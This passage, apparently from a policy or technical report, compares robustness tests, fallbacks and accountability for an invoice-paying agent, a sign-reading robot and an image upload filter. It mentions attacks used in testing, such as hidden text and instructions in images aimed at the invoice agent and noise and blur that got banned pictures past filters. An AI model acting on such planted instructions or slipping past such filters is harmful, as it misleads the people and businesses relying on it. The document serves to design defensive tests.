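| Test | 300 invoices with no failure | 300 runs with no failure, using dummies in place of people | 300 banned pictures, of which at most 20 pass |
| Ordinary work | Pays 90% of genuine invoices without help | Obeys 99% of genuine safety signs | Blocks under 1% of harmless pictures |
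| If it fails | The agent drafts payments and a person sends them | The robot works only behind a fence | Reviewers see pictures from new accounts before publication |
| After release | Staff compare payments with suppliers' statements each month | The manufacturer investigates every emergency stop | Reviewers check reports and a random sample of approved pictures |
| Who answers | The company's finance director | The manufacturer | The platform's head of safety |

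All three systems need a minimum standard for ordinary work, because an agent that never makes a payment and a filter that blocks every picture would otherwise pass the robustness tests. The operator should repeat each test after changing the model, the parser, the tools or the safety rules.

For the invoice agent, testers should use hidden text, instructions in images, altered digits and false details in plain view. In some cases, they should also give the payment code a false reading directly. This lets them measure how easily the model goes wrong separately from whether the code catches the mistake, which a single success rate would combine.

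A success rate alone can't justify deploying the robot. A collision in 1% of attacks would be intolerable, but 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a rate just below that. Showing a rate under one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the speed limiter and brakes work whatever the model commands, which engineers can check by sending the most dangerous commands themselves. The runs with signs and patches are then mainly useful for finding hazards the engineers overlooked.

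The upload filter has the most lenient level because it has the least protection behind it, and a stricter level might leave a platform with no filter at all. Some current services would probably still fail, since Alecci and colleagues got pictures past them with ordinary noise and blur. A platform whose filter failed could still use it on established accounts while reviewers checked pictures from new ones. That would slow publication for honest newcomers and expose more reviewers to disturbing material, and the platform should consider both effects when it sets the level.
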